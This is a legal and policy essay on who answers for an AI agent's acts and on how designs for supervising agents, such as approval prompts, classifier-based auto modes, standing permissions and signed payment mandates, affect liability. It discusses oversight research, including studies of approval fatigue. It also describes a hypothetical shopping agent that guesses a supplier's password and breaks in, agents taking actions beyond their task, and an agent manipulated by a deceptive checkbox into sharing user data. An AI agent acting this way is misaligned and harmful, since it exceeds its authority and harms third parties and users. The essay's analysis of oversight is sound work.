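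Senator Mark Warner has drafted a bill on the relationship between users, their AI agents and online platforms. *AI AGENT Act* (2026), a summary from his office, proposes that agents act transparently in the user's best interest and make clear to websites that they have valid authorisation. The FTC would keep a registry of trusted agents. Under these rules, Amazon would at least have known that Comet's assistant was visiting its site, but proof of a customer's permission would not settle whether Amazon could block the assistant.

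All of these are proposals, and the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". That is a better argument for Trahan's draft than for leaving the law alone, since under present law an injured supplier may have to prove carelessness, and a prosecutor may have nobody to charge.

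### Who should answer for an act that no supervisor saw

Scholars have proposed several ways to deal with such acts. The break-in tests their proposals better than an overnight purchase would, because the manager neither wanted nor saw the break-in. If the agent had only ordered the chairs, most of them could agree that the firm should pay.

Seng and Tan, the Singapore scholars who compared software with a beer-fetching dog, treat software as an instrument of its user. On their view, the user is legally responsible for what it does, because it has no legal existence apart from the person using it. Liability for this sort of harm still depends on carelessness, so a careful manager would owe the supplier nothing in negligence. The best objection to holding the manager responsible is that she is the person least able to understand the tool. A dog's owner knows roughly what it may do on the way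 to the shop, but the manager may have no idea that her shopping assistant can guess passwords.

Desai and Riedl use agency law as a guide without accepting that software can be a legal agent. Their reasoning about implied authority helps the manager, since a request for the lowest price does not reasonably include hacking a supplier's website. But there is no human assistant to bear the loss instead, and agency law alone does not determine whether the user or the developer should bear it.

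Lee proposes treating developers as "shadow principals", who stand behind the agent alongside the user. The label is partly apt, because a developer trains the model, can give it standing instructions that the user never sees, and can change its behaviour with an update while it is working for somebody else. On this approach the developer would be responsible for the break-in, perhaps together with the firm. The trade group that supported Amazon made a related point about Perplexity's control. But an agent normally acts for its principal, and the developer had no use for the supplier's price list. General influence over how a product behaves also differs from directing a particular act, so the Florida jury could find Tesla's car defective without deciding that Tesla was driving it.

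Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions. They would therefore judge the people and companies behind the programs by objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done. Their guiding principle is that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human with a machine. If a human buyer had guessed the password while working for the firm, the firm might well have had to compensate the supplier, and it should not avoid that liability by giving the job to software. Whoever designed the agent could also be liable for creating an unreasonable risk.

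This is the most convincing answer for compensation, and it would also have easily resolved the Air Canada case. It is weaker in criminal law. A court can pretend in a damages claim that the firm intended what its software did, but it would be unjust to imprison the manager on that basis. Legislators could create a separate offence of reckless deployment, as Hawley proposes, which would at least punish her for something she did.

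Gervais and Nay favour attribution without status, in which the law assigns an AI system's acts to somebody without making the system a legal person. This avoids an obvious danger of legal personality, that a company could leave its liabilities with software that owns nothing. It also answers the argument Air Canada supposedly made, but it doesn't settle whether the break-in should be attributed to the firm, the manager or the developer. For contracts, UNCITRAL's article 7 attributes the act to the person who uses the system for that purpose. That test is less suitable here, because nobody was using the agent to break in.

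Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts look at the agent itself for evidence about the people behind it, an approach they call operational agency. A court would examine how strongly the system pursued its goal, how well it could predict the results of its actions, and what safeguards it had. It would use these features as stand-ins for intention, foresight and care, trace them back to developers, businesses and users, and divide the responsibility among them. In the chair case, the court might learn that the agent had recognised the staff login, predicted that a guess would work, and had no safeguard to stop it from trying. Most of the responsibility would then probably fall on the developer, while a manager who had switched off a safeguard would take a larger share.

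The method is appealing when no human saw the act, because the agent's behaviour may be the only evidence. But an agent's relentless pursuit of a goal does not prove that any person wanted the harm, so a prosecutor would still face the difficulty that Weil described. The method is also expensive. A furniture supplier whose price list was stolen would need experts and detailed records of the agent's actions, and the developer may be the only one who has those records.

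## Which designs for supervising an AI agent make its acts the supervisor's own

The records a court would need after an AI agent's break-in exist only if someone designed the agent to keep them. The design also determines when the agent stops to consult its user, what the user can see at that point, and whether the user still has time to refuse. An office manager who buys chairs through an agent may not have chosen any of these features.

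### How people supervise AI agents now

The most cautious products ask before each action. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, by default asks before writing a file or running a command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Other products let the user approve a plan, which the agent then carries out without asking again. A user can also set standing permissions that allow some kinds of action, forbid others and require a prompt for the rest. Under monitoring, the user watches the agent work and can stop it. The user may instead only review the work once the agent has finished.

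In the terms of the office chair example, prompts are approval and standing permissions are templates. A plan has elements of both, because the manager accepts it before the agent acts but cannot know exactly what each step will involve. A review afterwards cannot prevent the agent's acts, although the manager may still be able to return the chairs.

Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found four kinds of oversight work: setting controls in advance, planning with the agent, watching it live and reviewing the result. They stress that some of this work is preventive, whereas earlier research mostly described people reacting to what an agent had already done.

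Prompts make long tasks tedious, so Anthropic also offers an auto mode, in which a program called a classifier sorts each action as safe or risky, checking for dangers such as mass deletion of files. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that this is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that auto mode would not have prevented the action in 11 percent of cases. If the grant for the chairs requires a named employee to decide, no classifier can meet that condition, however reliable it is.

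### Three set-ups, described as computations

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, classify supervision by how far a person's answers can change the result. They borrow the oracle machine from the theory of computation. This is a program that can pause, pass a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. Here the outside source, or oracle, is the supervisor. A question is a "real query" only if different answers could lead to different outputs, and stopping the program does not count as an output. This gives three set-ups:

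- Trivial monitoring has no real queries. The program would compute the same result whoever was watching, and the person can only let it finish or stop it. In mathematical terms, the program computes a total function, one with an output for every input, without the oracle's help.
- Endpoint action has exactly one real query, at the end, and the person's answer is the output. This is a many-one reduction, in which the program turns the whole problem into a single question for the oracle.
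- Involved interaction has more than one real query, and potentially any number, so each answer can change what the program does next. This is a Turing reduction that is not also a many-one reduction.

Their example is a route planner. It can offer the driver one route to accept or reject, or several to choose from. It can also ask about the purpose and timing of the trip, and may then recommend the train instead.

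Under this classification, a basket with only a "confirm" and a "cancel" button is trivial monitoring, because the manager can stop the order but not change it. That result is awkward for a lawyer, since pressing "confirm" is about the clearest way to make an order one's own. The power to refuse a $6,000 purchase also matters a great deal to the firm and the shop, even if a refusal counts as no output. The classification can also depend on a small detail of the product. The "cancel" button becomes a real query if the agent responds to it by offering a different basket.

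Chiodo and colleagues argue that choosing a set-up unavoidably involves a trade-off between responsibility and explainability. With endpoint action, it is easy to say who made the final choice, but that person may have seen only a score or a finished list and not know how the software produced it. In an involved interaction, the person understands and influences much more of the process. But each answer affects the next question, and each question affects how the person sees the problem, so it may be impossible to say afterwards whose contribution caused a mistake, even with a complete log.

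The mathematics supports only part of this. More real queries create more possible paths through the computation, which makes the outcome harder to predict. But courts can often assign responsibility without working out who contributed what. If the manager and her agent spend an hour refining a furniture order, the shop can treat the order as the firm's no matter which of them first suggested 40 chairs. The trade-off matters more when the firm tries to recover its loss from the developer or accuses the manager of carelessness.

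### What supervisors do in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found, from usage data for late 2025 and early 2026, that new users of Claude Code, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. Users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (continuous stretches of work), compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

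That is plausible, but an interruption proves only that someone was watching at that moment. For the 91 percent of turns without an interruption, we can't tell from the figures whether the person was watching and satisfied or not watching at all. Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

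Anthropic also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of them, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67 percent) than in very simple ones (87 percent). Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the actions, and nearly half of them were software engineering. Being involved in some way is also a much weaker condition than deciding, so most of the 73 percent might fail a rule that a person must decide.

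The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that users approve 93 percent of Claude Code's requests. This does not prove that users have stopped reading the requests, any more than it would for officials who nearly always agree with an accurate system. Knowing how often users approve requests they should have refused would help show whether they are reading them.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to approve or refuse every action. In a second group, an AI reviewer let some actions through and passed the rest, including all seven excessive ones, to the participant.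 The third group first wrote a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories, such as spending money and deleting things.

The people who decided whether to approve each action blocked about 60 percent of the excessive ones, compared with about 54 percent in the group with the AI reviewer and 40 percent in the group with standing rules. The rule-writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves, and they approved actions twice as often as they refused them. Participants approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group.

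No real money was at stake, and some of the "excessive" actions look rather helpful, such as a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which nearly everybody approved. Yan recruited some participants later and assigned them only to the standing rules, which weakens the comparison. The gap between the standing-rules group and the AI-reviewer group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple tests.

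The 133 approvals are security failures, but they are the easiest cases in the experiment to attribute to the user. A user who reads that the agent is about to buy a $25 lounge pass and approves has authorised the purchase, whatever she originally asked for. Approval prompts can therefore widen an agent's authority, one approval at a time, far beyond the task its user had in mind.

Approving a plan seems to help more with preventing problematic actions than with correcting them. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four strategies with 48 people on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but their users were not correspondingly better at correcting the ones that occurred. People's interventions depended partly on recognising that a risky moment needed their judgement. A reviewer who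 reads the record later may not do much better. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that an improved display of an agent's steps made people faster and more confident at finding errors, but not meaningfully more accurate.

Recognising the moment is even harder if a website is designed to hide it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built websites with 16 kinds of manipulative design. In one test, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o had to subscribe to a content creator. A confusingly worded checkbox led it to agree, without asking the user, to share the user's information for personalised advertising.

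The researchers then had 22 people do half of the tasks alone and supervise recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent, for the other half. On ten of the designs, supervisors avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone. They avoided it equally often on four and less often on two. But they avoided disguised information only 33.3 percent of the time. When a site falsely implied that users had to register, supervisors avoided the manipulation 25 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for people working alone.

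Each of these percentages is based on only about 11 people, and the agents are now old. The explanation may still hold for newer agents even if the percentages don't. Several participants looked only at what the agent had selected, and one said of a product the agent had clicked, "I did not even see other ones."

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, expect supervision to get worse with use. Repeated prompts lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve, and people who hand their work to an agent gradually lose the skills they need to check it. Their article is a position paper, and much of the research it cites concerns chatbots and older kinds of automation. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt more often is some evidence against their prediction, at least for programmers who learned to program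 before they had agents.

### Four hundred prompts in a day

If the manager's agent produces 400 prompts in an eight-hour shift, she has 72 seconds for each, provided that she takes no breaks, does no other work and the prompts arrive evenly. That is slightly more than Jeffrey Stephan spent on each foreclosure paper, and 60 times what Cigna's doctors spent on a claim. She could check a price in that time, but she could hardly also compare a basket with the staff list and read the shop's conditions. The firm presumably hired her to run an office, which would leave her even less time for each prompt.

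People seem to take much less time than that. Yan's participants who were asked to approve each action spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each. At that speed, 400 prompts would take 53 minutes. If four of them were excessive and the manager blocked 60 percent of those four, as the participants did, one or two would get through every day. The real number is probably higher, because nobody in the experiment had to stay alert for 400 prompts.

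If the firm cut the number to 20 by setting sensible permissions for small purchases, she could spend five minutes on each and still have more than six hours for her own job.

### What a payment mandate proves

Payment companies have reason to record what users approve because customers dispute charges. Google created its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) because payment systems are built for people who buy directly, which leaves it unclear who is liable when an agent buys instead. More than 60 firms, including Mastercard and American Express, supported AP2 at launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

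The protocol uses mandates, which are cryptographically signed records of an authorisation. A checkout mandate covers the purchase and a payment mandate covers the money. Each can be closed, meaning it concerns one finished transaction, or open, meaning it only sets limits.

If the manager is present, she sees the finished basket of 40 chairs for $6,000 and explicitly approves that purchase and its payment. If she will be away, she signs open mandates in advance, with constraints such as a budget and the cards the agent may use. The agent later fills a basket and, under AP2's "Human Not Present" mode, approves the closed mandates on her behalf. A signed receipt then records whether the payment went through.

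The shop and the payment company receive closed mandates in both modes, so a closed mandate alone does not prove that a person saw the basket. To check, they have to trace the records back to what the user signed. But in one model described in AP2's *Flow Examples*, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key in place of the user's. This does not necessarily make the mandate invalid, because a person can authorise somebody else to sign, as presidents do with the autopen. However, the signature then shows only that the provider vouches for the user's agreement.

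A mandate is good evidence that she or her provider authorised what it records and that nobody altered the record later. For a shop relying on UETA, it is much better proof than a password. But it does not prove that she read the basket or that the constraints expressed what she meant.

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) argues that the records are no help when an agent buys something the user did not approve. That seems too harsh if the purchase broke a limit in an open mandate, because the record would show that the user had never authorised it. The criticism is fair if the agent stayed within every limit and still made a mistake, such as ordering 40 chairs under a $10,000 budget when the firm needed four.

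EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, is working on the same problem. It is developing a way for the companies involved in a payment to see what the consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

### The chair order under each design

In the table below, the firm needed 4 chairs at $150 each, and its agent ordered 40 in every row except the one on a hidden term. The grant that pays for the chairs requires the manager to decide personally on each purchase. The answers apply the older rules on contracts, signatures and official decisions.

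| Design or problem | Must the firm pay the shop? | Did the manager personally decide? | Was she at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She confirms a prompt that shows "40 chairs, $6,000" | Yes | Yes if she read it, doubtful if not | Probably |
| She approves a plan to "buy chairs for the new staff" | Yes | To buy chairs, but not to buy 40 | Perhaps, for accepting a plan with no quantity |
| Her standing permission allows one chair per new name, and the staff list is wrong | Yes | No | Not if the rule was sensible and she had tested it |
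| She monitors a log and has ten minutes to cancel, but misses the entry | Yes | No | Only if watching was a realistic part of her job |
| She reviews the week's orders on Friday | Yes, unless the shop accepts a return | No | Not for the order, perhaps for a slow return |
| Misleading prompt: it shows 4 chairs, but the agent orders 40 | Probably | Only to buy 4 | No, unless she knew that the prompts were unreliable |
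| Hidden term: the agent orders 4 chairs and accepts a monthly service plan that its prompt omits | For the chairs; doubtful for the plan | For the chairs only | Probably not |
| Act outside the permission: the limit was 4 chairs | Probably, unless the shop could see the limit | No | Perhaps, if she could have enforced the limit and did not |
| Silence after notice: she reads "40 chairs, $6,000" in the log and lets the time run out | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |

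The firm usually has to pay. The design of the supervision hardly affects that, but it affects the other two columns much more. Only a prompt that she actually reads makes "yes" a reasonably safe answer to the question about the grant.

The misleading prompt gives the firm only a weak argument against the shop. A person who signs a document can often avoid being bound by it if the other party misrepresented what was in it, but here the misrepresentation came from the firm's own tool, and the shop never saw the prompt. The firm would have a better argument if the shop had caused the error, for example by listing single chairs on a page that sold them in boxes of ten. Otherwise it has to rely on the law of mistake, or on a rule like UNCITRAL's optional article 8, and then on whatever claim it has against the developer.

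For the hidden term, a court would have to decide whether the firm had notice of something its agent had processed but no person had seen. A firm that sends software to read a web page should probably be bound by what was plainly on the page, since otherwise it would be better off never looking. That reasoning is much weaker if the shop hid the service plan behind a pre-ticked box. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) describes a new standard that addresses this by recording the terms an agent accepts before it buys and by pausing at higher-risk choices until a person approves. The article notes that a consumer who sets a $3,000 budget for a holiday has not approved every choice the agent makes within it.

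Consent to the use of personal data is different, because European law requires it to be specific and informed. Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Consent*, describe browsing agents that may answer cookie requests without their users knowing there was anything to decide. A website would have trouble showing that such a user was informed, so the agent's click could fail as consent even if another click on the same visit binds the user to buy a chair.

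Putting the permission in a mandate may matter when an order exceeds that permission. The shop never sees a private instruction, but if it or the payment company can check an order for 40 against a signed limit of four, neither can easily claim that it reasonably relied on the order.

A supervisor's silence after she is notified of an order matters less than it seems to whether the firm must pay, because the order was already the firm's and needed no ratification. Her silence does matter to the question of fault, but a notification is weak evidence of what she knew if it was one of 400 that day, as easy to overlook as the emails that Knight Capital's staff ignored.

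### Whether a supervisor should bear an error that she could not have caught

Suppose the prompt was accurate, but it was the supervisor's 312th that day, and tests show that hardly anyone would have noticed the mistake. The argument for making the supervisor's side pay is that the shop had even less chance to prevent the error, while the firm chose to use an agent, gains from its speed, and can limit what it does or insure against its mistakes. The Kansas court took this view of Keith Baker's cruise control. Also, if firms were excused when supervision was impossible, a firm could improve its legal position by sending its employees more prompts than they could read.

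On the other hand, blaming a person for failing to do what nobody could have done seems unfair, and it draws attention away from whoever designed the impossible job. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes this danger. Chiodo and colleagues add the example of the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris. The alarm system's message to the monitoring office gave no exact location. The employee on duty was working alone on only his third day, and a guard went to check the wrong building. More than 30 minutes passed before anyone called the fire brigade. Disciplining the new employee would not have fixed the system's unclear messages.

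They are therefore wary of holding a human supervisor solely liable unless the supervisor was malicious or seriously negligent. They suggest that courts might learn from English cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could prove which employer's fibres had caused the disease, so in 2006 the House of Lords made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it had caused. The comparison is imperfect because each of those employers had wrongly exposed the worker to danger, whereas a careful user and a careful developer may have done nothing wrong.

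Both arguments are sound, but the first is about the firm and the second is about the manager. The firm can owe the shop $6,000 and still have no good reason to discipline the manager. In California, the firm also cannot defend against a claim for harm by saying the agent acted autonomously. A private person who uses a shopping agent at home is a harder case, because she both chose to delegate and could not keep up. A developer or card company can absorb such losses much more easily than she can, which is a good reason to protect consumers by statute even if a business in the same position has to pay.

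### What negligent oversight would mean

To show that somebody negligently supervised an AI agent, a claimant would have to prove that the supervisor owed a duty of care, was less careful than a reasonable person would have been, and so caused the harm. The law has no settled account of what a reasonable supervisor does. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer from an American research institute, offers a starting point. According to a summary published by the Social Science Research Council, it draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and gives four components of effective oversight:

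- adequate knowledge of what the system can and cannot do;
- sufficient observation of its actions;
- meaningful control over its behaviour;
- timely intervention when it fails.

The manager depends on other people for most of the first three. The developer decides what the log shows and where the stop button is, and the manager's employer decides whether she gets any training. A court should ask whether she intervened in time only if she had the information and the means to do so, and a log that read "furniture order completed" would not have given her that information.

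How much checking is reasonable depends on what it costs and what it prevents. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is careless to skip a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose a proper check takes the manager one minute and her time costs $36 an hour, so B is 60 cents. For a box of pens, with a one-in-1,000 chance of a $100 mistake, P × L is 10 cents, and she can reasonably let the order through unread. For a large furniture order, with a one-in-500 chance of a $54,000 mistake, P × L is $108, and not checking would be careless.

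These numbers are invented, but the contrast would hold even if they were quite different. It is a reason not to use the same prompt for every action. Checking all 400 properly would take 6 hours and 40 minutes, most of it spent on small purchases such as pens. A reasonable firm would set automatic limits for those and have the manager check only the few actions that could do real damage.

The firm and the developer would have their own duties. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate pauses at important points and to help users keep track of what an agent is doing. They also say that organisations that use agents should train supervisors to notice their own fatigue, rotate them, and preserve their skills. Courts may be slow to treat these recommendations as legal duties, since few firms follow them yet. Still, a firm that gave one untrained employee 400 prompts a day would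 find it hard to use her clicks as proof that it had taken care.

Causation may be the hardest part to prove. A claimant usually has to show that proper care would more probably than not have prevented the harm. Yan's participants, who saw every action described in plain language, blocked about 60 percent of the excessive ones, just above the 50 percent threshold. In the study by Tang and colleagues, disguised information deceived two-thirds of supervisors. If attentive people usually miss a certain kind of error, the manager's failure to look at her screen probably did not cause the loss. The claimant would have a stronger argument about the agent's settings, because a spending limit of $1,000 would have stopped a $6,000 order whether or not anyone was watching.
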